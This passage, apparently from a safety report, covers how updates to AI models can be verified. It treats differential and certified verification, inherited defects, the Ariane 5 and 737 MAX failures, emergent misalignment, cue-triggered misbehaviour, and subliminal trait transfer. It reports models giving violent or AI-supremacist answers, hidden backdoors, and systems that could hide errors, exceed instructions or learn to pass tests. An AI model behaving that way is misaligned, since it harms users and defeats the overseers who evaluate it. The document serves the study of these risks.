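Most of this work concerns simple networks in which each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies relu(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a neuron's input x lies between 0 and 10, and an update raises its weight from 2 to 2.1, so its output changes from relu(2x) to relu(2.1x). A verifier that examines each network separately computes that the old output lies between 0 and 20 and the new one between 0 and 21. From those ranges alone, the change could be anything from −20 (0 minus 20) to 21 (21 minus 0). But both networks receive the same x, so the change is 0.1x, which lies between 0 and 1.

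Differential verification keeps this information by tracking the difference itself from layer to layer. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, introduced the approach. If a neuron's input changes from a to a′ and its weight from w to w′, then

w′a′ − wa = w′(a′ − a) + (w′ − w)a

The first term is the difference carried forward from earlier layers, and the second is the difference added by the update to this layer's weights. If the next weight in the example rises from 3 to 3.1, the output changes by at most 3.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.1. Computing each model's output range separately would only show that the change is between −60 and 65.1.

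When a neuron's input could be either positive or negative, ReluDiff has to approximate, because ReLU behaves differently in different parts of the region. If the resulting bound is too loose to prove the statement, ReluDiff checks some sample inputs for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the region into smaller ones and repeats the analysis.

Paulsen and colleagues first tried verifiers on two identical copies of a network. ReluDiff proved in under a second that their outputs were the same. Of two leading tools for verifying single networks, one timed out after several hours and the other could not prove it. They then compared networks before and after rounding the weights from 32 bits to 16. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 statements, and no other tool proved more than 413. The largest network, which recognised handwritten digits, had 4,096 hidden neurons. ReluDiff proved all 100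 statements about it when only three pixels could vary, but just 22 of 100 when every pixel could vary slightly.

Later, *NeuroDiff* (2020) refined the approximations, and *DiffRNN* (2020) extended the method to networks that process sequences. In one *DiffRNN* example, tracking the difference narrowed the range of possible change from [−1.91, 1.93] to [−0.34, 0.54].

### Small differences and changed decisions

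A bound on the difference in scores satisfies the third premise for the inputs it covers, but it may not show that the new network's classifications are unchanged. Suppose a filter gives "harmful" a score of 0.501 and "harmless" a score of 0.499. A change of 0.002 in either score could affect the outcome, so a proof that no score moved by more than 0.01 would not prove that the filter still blocks the same requests.

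*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that replaces simple ranges with zonotopes, which are sets that also record how several values vary together. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN, its median speed was more than 300 times that of a leading general verifier. But tracking differences did not help to prove that two networks always choose the same class. Teuber and colleagues argue that differential verification has this limit whichever kind of set it uses, so they propose requiring agreement only where the network is confident. Their tool certified 327% more cases of this weaker property than the general verifier did.

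These proofs are also hard to scale. Even for simple relu networks, proving that two versions always choose the same class is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, applied the same technique to a related problem, where one network receives two slightly different inputs. Their method handled one layer of 500 neurons or six layers of 50, while the previous best could handle 15 neurons. By comparison, each layer of Gemma 2 2B produces 2,304 activations per token.

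The problem is easier if the proof doesn't have to cover every input. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) proves that the outputs of a network and its compressed version differ by at most ε on at least a given share of the input region. This distinguishes a compressed network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs from one that deviates on 10%, although both would fail a test that covers every input. The paper tests the method on aircraft collision avoidance and small image classifiers. When the concern is misuse, however, an attacker may be looking for inputs in the remaining 0.5%.

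### Reusing an old proof

Incremental verification tries to reuse a proof about one network to prove the same property for an updated version with less work. A verifier often has to split a hard proof into a tree of cases, such as a neuron's output being positive or zero. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), Ugare and colleagues start the proof for the updated network from the old tree instead of a single undivided case. They first modify the tree to favour the splits that helped most in the original proof.

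The verifier still has to prove every case for the new network, so the result is a full check that reuses earlier work. It doesn't depend on the first premise, that the baseline was acceptable. If the old network lacked the property, reusing the old tree might slow the verifier down, but the verifier could not certify a new network that had the same defect.

How much of a proof can be reused depends on how similar the two networks are internally. *MUC-G4* (2025) found that old proofs carried over well to networks with rounded weights, but less well to networks compressed by removing connections or neurons. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) covers the case where the network stays the same but the question changes, for example to cover a different range of inputs.

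Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, deal with uncertainty about a system's environment. They describe the environment with equations, such as those for a car's motion, and whenever they modify the equations, they also modify the controller and its safety proof. The system starts with several possible sets of equations, takes only actions that are safe under all of them, and discards any set that its observations contradict. The guarantee holds only if at least one set is accurate.

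### A region of safe weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, try to make a new proof unnecessary by limiting where training can go. They start with a score φ, such as the share of wrong answers, for which lower is better. An update mechanism M takes the current weights θ and a new dataset D′ and produces a change to the weights. The mechanism is δ-safe if, for every possible D′,

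average of φ(θ + M(θ, D′)) ≤ δ

The average is over a stated distribution of inputs, and δ is a fixed limit on the score itself, unlike the tolerated loss in the earlier examples. "Every possible D′" includes data chosen by an attacker. The definition doesn't require the model to perform well on the new task, so a mechanism that never changes the weights is δ-safe if the baseline is within the limit.

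To build a more useful mechanism, they look for a locally invariant domain, a connected region of possible weights that contains θ and in which every point satisfies the limit. As an invented example, take a filter with the two weights 2 and −1 that flags a message if its score is zero or higher. Two harmful messages have activations (3, 1) and (1, 1):

- The first message scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5.
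- The second scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1.

If each weight can move by up to 0.5, the worst case is weights of 1.5 and −1.5, which give scores of 3 and 0. The filter still flags both messages. So the square where the first weight lies between 1.5 and 2.5 and the second between −1.5 and −0.5 is a locally invariant domain for this property.

A larger domain lets later training change the weights more, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest one. Finding it exactly is intractable, because it could have any shape in a space with one dimension per weight, and every point inside has to satisfy the limit. They consider only simple shapes, mainly boxes that give each weight an interval, and check them with interval bound propagation. This technique passes ranges through the network, much like the separate ranges in the relu example. It produces a worst-case score for the whole box and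 takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary run. The score is safe but pessimistic, partly because the technique assumes the worst weights separately for each example, although no single model could have all of them.

An optimiser then widens the box, with a penalty whenever the worst-case score exceeds δ. Accuracy changes in jumps, so the optimiser can't use it directly. The search uses a smooth substitute instead, but the final certificate uses the real accuracy.

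The largest box the search finds is not always the most useful. In one run, the boxes that left the most room to learn the next task appeared early. The later, larger ones mostly widened the intervals for weights that hardly mattered and kept the important weights almost fixed. The researchers therefore save several boxes along the way and choose among them when the next update arrives.

### Why many updates do not weaken the guarantee

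A developer can use any training method with a certified box. After each step, a program projects the weights onto the box by moving any weight outside its interval to the nearest end of that interval. In the filter example, if a training step produces weights of 2.9 and −1.2, the program changes 2.9 to 2.5 and leaves −1.2 as it is.

The box stays where it is however many updates follow. A rule that lets each weight move by 0.5 from its *latest* value permits the same first update but gives much less protection afterwards:

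| Updates | Lowest scores inside the fixed box | Lowest scores with a new tolerance each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| 2 | 3 and 0 | 1 and −1 |
| 3 | 3 and 0 | −1 and −2 |

With the second rule, the filter may miss one of the two harmful messages after two updates and both after three. A bound from differential verification has the same weakness if the developer applies it to one update at a time. For a property certified over a fixed box, the fifth premise holds automatically, because no update can reduce the margin the certificate guarantees.

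When a model learns several tasks in succession, the developer can compute a domain for each and keep the weights in their intersection. If the box for a second task allows the filter's first weight to lie between 2.2 and 3.0, that weight must stay between 2.2 and 2.5 to satisfy both tasks. The intersection can only shrink as tasks are added, so a long series of updates leaves less room for learning. A developer who has kept some data from the old tasks can compute a new box around the current weights, which may restore some of that room without changing the limits on the old tasks.

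The certificate also has to allow for sampling error, since developers measure the score on a finite set of N examples. For a score between 0 and 1 and a confidence of 1 − β, the worst-case score measured over the box must be no higher than

δ − √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the correction is 3.9 percentage points, so the measured worst case must be 6.1% or lower to guarantee at most 10% errors. This formula is poorly suited to rare failures. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the correction alone exceeds it until there are about 1.5 million examples. If no example failed anywhere in the box, about 3,000 would be enough, by the same calculation as for a regression test with no failures.

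The examples must be drawn at random from the stated distribution and be separate from those used to choose the box. One valid certificate then covers all later updates, whereas approving each update statistically adds another chance of error.

### What the experiments certified

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first divided the handwritten digits of MNIST into five tasks of two digits each. They trained a small network on the tasks one after another and averaged the results over 100 runs. All the methods they compared did well when the network was given the pair each digit belonged to. When it had to choose among all the digits seen so far, accuracy fell as tasks were added, but the certified method remained competitive with methods that offer no guarantees. With 15,000 stored examples, it did better than A-GEM, which also stores old data. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, including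 13 to compute the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

The guarantee can greatly restrict learning. In another MNIST experiment, accuracy on the second task averaged only 20% with an ordinary box. It rose to 73% when the researchers used some data from the second task to choose the box and froze 82.5% of the weights, though results varied widely between runs. Without that data, the best average was 39%. A developer who knows roughly what the model will learn next can therefore choose a much more useful box.

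For the photographs in CIFAR-10, the researchers trained an entire ResNet18 network on the first task, then updated only its final classifier. In telling animals from vehicles, the certified method was consistently more accurate than competing methods, but its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy those methods achieved in practice.

In the experiments with language models, the certificates cover only a small classifier on top of the model, not the model itself. The researchers used five models that turn text into lists of numbers and left those models unchanged. On top of each, they trained a single layer to recognise hate speech in one dataset, then updated that layer on five other datasets. The updates sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new data, but the certificates often guaranteed that the layer would keep substantial accuracy on the original task. The researchers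 also took a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of English reviews and updated it on text in eight languages. Its accuracy was comparable to that achieved with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method that discourages changes to important weights but provides no guarantee.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, applied certified boxes to reinforcement learning. In one of their tests, an agent crosses a frozen lake, drawn as a 4 × 4 grid, without falling into holes. It then learns a second layout with the holes in different places. For every position in the first layout where some move is dangerous, the certificate guarantees that the agent's preferred move is safe. The table gives averages over ten runs:

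| Training on the second layout | Dangerous positions handled safely, first layout | Crossings without a fall, first layout | Success on the second layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| Certified box | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Anisimov and colleagues could list every dangerous position, so they needed no correction for sampling. On the largest grid they tried, 8 × 8, the certified agent did somewhat worse on the new layout but remained safe on the old one. The guarantee assumes that the agent always takes its top-ranked move, whereas language models usually pick tokens partly at random. It also covers only the old layout, so the updated agent could still be unsafe on the new one.

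### Limits of a certified region

A certified region can preserve a property only if the baseline has it. The developer also has to write the property as a measurable score on a stated distribution, which is much easier for classification errors than for honesty. Even with a good score, an update inside the region could add a backdoor if the trigger never appears in that distribution.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a publisher could let customers fine-tune a model while guaranteeing that it keeps its original alignment. That could work if the publisher runs the training and does the projection, but someone who has downloaded the weights can skip the projection.

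Network size is the main practical obstacle. The bounds loosen as networks get deeper and wider, and uncertainty in the early layers widens the range of possible outputs the most. In a deep network, the certified intervals for those layers may be so narrow that the layers are effectively frozen.

Training can keep a large model's weights within fixed limits, but this doesn't guarantee safe behaviour unless someone has certified those limits. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) taught new facts to models with up to 27 billion weights. Each model's published file stored rounded weights, and training could move a weight only among values that round to the same stored value. Rounding the updated weights therefore recovers the original file, which the researchers confirmed for 24 billion weights at once. But when they took a model whose training had gone badly wrong and moved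 its weights back within the limits, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was still about 2.1 million, compared with about 11 for a working model in the same study. The researchers therefore do not claim that the safety and performance checks on the original release apply to the updated model.

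## Inherited defects and changed circumstances

A limit on what an update can change is useful only if the baseline was acceptable and people still use the model in the circumstances it was approved for. These are the first two premises of the differential argument, and comparing the updated model with the baseline tests neither.

### Why shared defects cancel out

Suppose a baseline gives wrong dosage advice in answer to 40 of 1,000 medical questions. Fine-tuning leaves this defect alone but changes the model's tone. The comparison is then a subtraction:

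new model − baseline = (shared behaviour + defect + change of tone) − (shared behaviour + defect) = change of tone

The 40 wrong answers have dropped out. A more sensitive comparison would not bring them back, because the true difference is zero.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, measured a harmless flaw of this kind, the tendency to give one answer where many would do. They gave successive stages of the open model Olmo-3-7B 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly". They made each request 30 times directly and once in each of 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They counted a model as biased on a request if its most common answer made up more than 65% of the direct replies. They then multiplied that share by the share of scenarios that produced the same answer, and called the bias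 deep if the result was above 0.40 and shallow otherwise. After supervised fine-tuning, the model chose the monarch butterfly in 100% of direct replies and 93% of scenarios, a deep bias of 0.93.

| Stage | Requests with a deep bias | Requests with a shallow bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |
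| Total change, in points | +2.8 | +30.9 |

A reviewer who compared the finished model with the pretrained one would see a large rise in shallow biases but hardly notice the deep ones, because their number stayed about the same. That number can stay steady even as some biases disappear and others replace them. Many biases were inherited, but far from all. Among the deepest biases after supervised fine-tuning, 62% had the same favourite answer as in the pretrained model, compared with 21% among the shallowest.

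Vo and colleagues also conclude that deep biases are harder to remove. That is true of changing the prompt, which eliminated about 15% of the deep biases and 23% of the shallow ones. Further training eliminated about two fifths of each, so its effects on the two differ only when the reduction is measured in percentage points.

A comparison with the baseline can show progress in a model that is still poor. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained several models on different mixtures of text about AI, then gave them identical post-training. They tested whether each model chose an aligned or a misaligned action in scenarios involving issues such as deception and power-seeking. A model pretrained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. After post-training, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, it still chose the misaligned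 action 34% of the time. A model whose pretraining text included about 1% synthetic documents about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time both before and after. Judged only by change from the baseline, the first model looks better because it improved by 11 points and the second did not improve.

Security flaws can also pass from one version to the next. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (2024) cites a finding that fine-tuned models inherited backdoors and similar weaknesses from their pretrained models about half the time.

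Other defects do begin in post-training, and a comparison with the base model can catch them. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that four of five pretrained models gave in to biasing cues in the prompt only 0.2% to 4% as often as their aligned versions did. But a developer who compared a sycophantic chat model with an equally sycophantic predecessor would miss the problem. The defects that a comparison misses depend on the baseline, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the choice of a reference model as an open research question. Using several baselines helps, but the comparison still misses any flaw that they all share with the new model. A full check doesn't have this gap because it tests the new model against a fixed limit. If the limit is 10 wrong answers, a model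 that gives 40 fails, however many the earlier model gave.

### Ariane 5: old software on a new trajectory

A part can also work well in its original system and fail in a new one. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to navigation software that was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had never failed in this way.

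The faulty code aligned the navigation unit before lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the crew on the ground could quickly restart a countdown interrupted at the last moment. Ariane 5 had no use for this feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The failure then took four steps:

1. The code converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value stayed safely below the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the value went over.
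2. The error shut down the backup navigation unit and, a fraction of a second later, the active one, which ran identical software.
3. The main computer treated the active unit's error report as flight data.
4. It swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up.

Comparing the navigation software of Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 would have revealed almost nothing, because the important difference was in the flight path. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the navigation unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on it. Simulations of the whole flight did use the new trajectory, but they simulated the navigation units' output instead of using the real units.

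The reviews also missed a faulty justification. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error, but they protected only four and left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload. They believed the horizontal value was physically limited or had a large safety margin, but the code contained no record of that reasoning. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 signals would have exposed the fault.

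### The Boeing 737 MAX: an unchanged sensor and a new function

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as a modified version of an earlier 737, under a certificate from 1967. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

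The FAA's Changed Product Rule is a legally binding differential check. A manufacturer has to assess only the parts of an aircraft that it changes and the areas those changes affect. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, examined how the rule had worked. The FAA set up this international panel after the 737 MAX crashes.

One of the changes was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. It relied on a sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The sensing system was the same as on the earlier 737, and MCAS did not alter it, so it counted as unaffected even though it could affect MCAS. Preliminary information suggested that both crashes involved an interaction between the sensing system and MCAS. The FAA (2021) later listed reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue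 in its own review, and repeated MCAS commands as the second. Panel members recommended extending the process to "areas affecting a change".

The certification work also left out much about MCAS. Boeing first designed it for high-speed turns and later adapted it to low speeds, where it acted much more aggressively. The panel found that the safety assessments did not consistently reflect this change, and that nobody had designed tests of how pilots would cope with the function. Boeing assumed that pilots would react at once to high control forces, but the crews in the accidents did not respond as expected. Because the description of MCAS was removed from the draft crew manual, the FAA board responsible for training requirements was not fully aware of the function.

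The rule's narrow scope was only part of the problem, because MCAS was a change and should have received a thorough review anyway. Even so, the panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rules in treating the MAX as a modified aircraft. It judged the process effective for separate changes but inadequate for cumulative effects, interactions between systems, and human factors.

### The same tendency with more power

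AI products could fail in similar ways. Suppose a safety filter reads only the first 5,000 tokens of a conversation because the old product allowed no more. If the new product allows 250,000, the unchanged filter can miss almost all of a long conversation.

Suppose a component misreads one invoice in 500, which is tolerable while a clerk checks the amounts. An update then lets the model pay invoices by itself. The update doesn't affect the component, so a reviewer who traces only the update's effects may never examine the component. The reviewer also has to identify which existing parts the new function depends on.

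The model's own tendencies can become more dangerous in the same way. If a model exceeds its instructions in 1 of every 1,000 actions, independently each time, the chance that it does so at least once in a task of n actions is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is 1% for 10 actions and 39% for 500. Letting the model work longer without supervision therefore makes the problem much more common per task, even though comparing the two versions action by action shows no difference.

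New tools can make a model's mistakes more harmful, since a model with a terminal can run a destructive command itself. If a model tends to hide its errors, greater ability can also make them harder to catch, because the model can hide them better.

Testing both versions under the new conditions does not solve the problem if the reviewer looks only at the difference between them. The old model might do just as badly with a terminal, but nobody had approved it for use with one, so the reviewer needs to test the new model against the standard under those conditions.

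### Newly pretrained models

Sometimes a developer pretrains a new base model from scratch and applies a post-training recipe that worked well before. The new model has no direct ancestor, so subtracting an older model's weights would not isolate the effect of an update. An approved recipe may not produce an acceptable model again, because the base model also influences the result. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the same recipe led to misalignment rates of 34% and 9%.

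Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found a similar influence in reward models. They had ten reward models score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement and freedom, and those built on Google's Gemma to words about love and relationships. The difference persisted when the researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings, and it was already present in the pretrained models' word probabilities.

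To separate the two influences, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both their own fine-tuning data and each other's, three times per combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a "90% survival rate" to a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data, but neither grouping was tight. On a measure of separation with a maximum of 1, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by data scored 0.03. The main experiment covered only two base models and used a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, though the pattern recurred in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

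A developer can still compare a newly pretrained model's behaviour with an older model's, or use a crosscoder built to compare different architectures. But the developer no longer has reason to expect the differences to be few or confined to one area, so these comparisons can only supplement a full check of the new model.

### Systems that learn in use

Developers normally freeze a model's weights before evaluating it, so that people use the same model that evaluators tested. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) considers what would happen if the weights kept changing in response to users. In one scenario, a coding assistant refuses a request and the user objects that the work is legitimate security testing. Many such users are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from what satisfies them, it may gradually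 refuse less often, even though nobody attacked it or decided to relax its rules.

The scenario is hypothetical. The initiative wrote in January 2026 that learning of this kind had not reached the most advanced models at scale. Such learning changes the model's weights, whereas a memory feature only stores text for the model to read later. An operator can delete a harmful document from memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful habit from the weights.

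When a system learns continuously, reviewers have no fixed version to approve. The initiative suggests logging what the system learns, setting a maximum distance it can drift from the version that evaluators tested, and evaluating it again whenever it exceeds that limit. Choosing the distance is difficult because a small KL divergence can hide a large rise in rare harmful behaviour, and certified limits on the weights work only for small networks so far. Constant testing doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the system might learn from the tests how to pass them.

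A simpler approach is to let a copy of the model learn, freeze the copy at intervals and check each frozen version before users receive it. Reviewers then once again have a fixed model to check, but users have to wait for the improvements.

### What the approval of a baseline requires

A defender of differential checks can reply that they supplement a full check of the baseline rather than replace it. The developer examines the baseline thoroughly once, then uses comparisons to extend that result to its successors. This reply is fair because the argument for differential checks explicitly assumes an acceptable baseline. But every later approval then depends on the original one, so the developer needs a dated full check, a record of the assumptions about use, and a trigger for repeating the check.

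The date matters because tests improve and attackers learn. Anthropic's revised risk rating in September 2026 showed that an assessment can become outdated even when the models don't change. Repeating a full check also gives the developer another chance to find an inherited defect. If one full check has a 20% chance of missing a defect, approving ten successors by comparison doesn't reduce that chance. A second full check with an independent 20% chance of missing it would reduce the risk to 4%. Rerunning the same tests would help much less, because they would probably miss the same things.

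The assumptions have to be written where later reviewers will find them. On Ariane 5, the project partners had agreed on the decision to leave some variables unprotected, but the volume of documents left it "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended stating every restriction on a component's use and giving justification documents as much attention as code. For an AI agent, part of such a record might look like this:

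| Assumption in the full check | Event that ends it | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every payment | The agent can pay up to $100 by itself | Tests of errors and fraud in payments |
| At most 20 actions without supervision | The limit rises to 500 | Tests of long tasks |
| Conversations of at most 5,000 tokens | The limit rises to 250,000 | Tests of the filter and of refusals in long conversations |
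| Fine-tuned from a named base model | The developer pretrains a new base model | The whole check |

Aviation law already has triggers like these. FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), written by an advisory committee, quotes the current rule, under which a change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification "do not remain valid". The manufacturer must then normally meet the latest safety requirements for the change and the areas it affects. If a change is so extensive that it calls for a nearly complete investigation, the aircraft needs a new certificate and all of it must meet the latest requirements. The closest equivalent in AI is a newly pretrained model. The committee's earlier report, FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), recommends using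 a designated reference design to decide when an aircraft has changed enough to need a new certificate.

The Changed Product Rule had a trigger, yet the 737 MAX received its approval under that rule, so a trigger alone is not enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review complained in 2019 that the rule did not clearly define words such as "substantial" and "affect". In July 2026, the advisory committee was still proposing definitions, including one for "assumptions used for certification". A numerical limit, such as 20 unsupervised actions, leaves less room for argument about whether an assumption still holds.

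If a product gains new tools and more autonomy with every release, these triggers will fire often and the developer will save little work. The developer can avoid this by testing the baseline under wider conditions than its first product needs, for example on tasks of 500 actions when the product allows only 20. This helps only with conditions that someone thought to include. Ariane's navigation unit passed environmental tests that went beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need, but none included the new trajectory.

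## Small changes with wide effects, and changes that interact

A developer with a sound baseline and unchanged conditions of use still has to judge the update itself. Experiments with narrow fine-tuning show that a small or harmless-looking change can have large effects. Changes that were each acceptable alone can also be unacceptable together, and a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows the risk of assuming otherwise.

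### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and didn't warn the user about them. According to Nature Asia, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a set of questions unrelated to code, it also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers recommended violence or suggested AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

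The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the 20% came from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. A language model judged the answers. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a minimum meant to exclude nonsense.

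*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets from the original study. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers, but users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. A reviewer who read only the answers could not have told this second dataset apart from the harmful one. Neither control dataset made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that the second was harmless because nothing in it implied bad intentions.

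The spread of the misbehaviour is partly predictable. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far the original model's activations for each of 822 real user prompts were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts tended to produce the most harmful answers. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. A reviewer could use this distance to decide which prompts to test first. The same training content caused about half as much misalignment when the researchers presented it as code instead of advice.

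Incidental features of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the effect in one Qwen model and at first found that 40 examples of safe financial advice undid it. The model then stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the risky advice misaligned the model again.

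The largest comparison so far is *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), in which Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They measured eight behaviours, including deception and discrimination, on prompts outside the subject of the training. To compare behaviours that started at different rates, they expressed each increase as a share of the largest increase possible:

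Δ = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

For example, a rise from 20% to 60% gives a score of 0.5. The average score ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, because its results on ordinary benchmarks also fell by almost seven percentage points. The Qwen model may have scored so low because the training method left much of its unusual architecture unchanged.

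Domingues and colleagues also show that the usual eight questions are a poor guide to which behaviours changed. On average across the models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18. Two fine-tuned models with identical rates of misaligned answers to the eight questions typically differed by 0.28 on at least one measured behaviour, about four times what sampling noise would explain. The researchers trained each combination only once, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

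### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

In a realistic training run, a few bad examples would be mixed with many good ones. Mixing in good examples weakened the traces that researchers found in activations, and also makes emergent misalignment harder to detect in a model's answers.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. They then made the questions resemble the training data by adding an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a piece of Python text. The model trained on 20% insecure code then gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

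The cue can also be a subject. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

Further training on good examples reduced the problem but didn't remove it. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, a model previously trained on insecure code still gave misaligned answers about 0.4% of the time with the coding cue, roughly ten times as often as without it. The control dataset in which users ask for insecure code also had a hidden effect on GPT-4.1. Models trained on it looked normal on the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing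 materials for a class. GPT-4o showed no clear effect of this kind.

A regression suite can therefore fail to detect a change because none of its prompts contains the cue. Reading the training data is still useful for designing the tests, since a reviewer can then add prompts that resemble the data.

### The size of the change

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that a small update can be harmful in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. A developer who examines only updates above a size limit could therefore miss harmful ones.

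They compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which is cheaper. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small adapter alongside them. The adapter's rank limits how complicated a change it can make. A rank-1 adapter adds only one of the simple parts that singular value decomposition would find in a weight change, and higher ranks add more. All the models learned from the same 6,000 examples of insecure code:

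| Training method | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 10.4% |
| Rank-8 adapter | 7.4% |
| Rank-32 adapter | 5.1% |
| Rank-64 adapter | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% |

Full fine-tuning moved the model's activations about 1.75 times as far as the rank-1 adapter did, yet it caused almost no broad misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens a general tendency to misbehave that the model already has.

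Full fine-tuning can still be harmful. It made about 22% of answers misaligned when the training data was bad medical advice instead of insecure code. Each adapter in the table also comes from only one training run, and in two smaller Qwen models the misalignment rate stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. But the result shows that ranking updates by size can be very different from ranking them by harm.

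### Subliminal learning

Insecure code at least looks bad to an expert. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data look harmless but still pass on a trait from one model to another. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers give a model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers.
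3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A copy of the original model, the student, learns from the remaining sequences. A second student learns from numbers that the model wrote without the trait, as a control.

The first student then often names owls as its favourite animal. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with other preferences, using 10,000 sequences for each. In one case, a Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. They also trained a simple classifier to tell the sequences of a panda-loving teacher from those of the control. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. A more powerful classifier might do better, but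 a person reading the numbers could not tell them apart.

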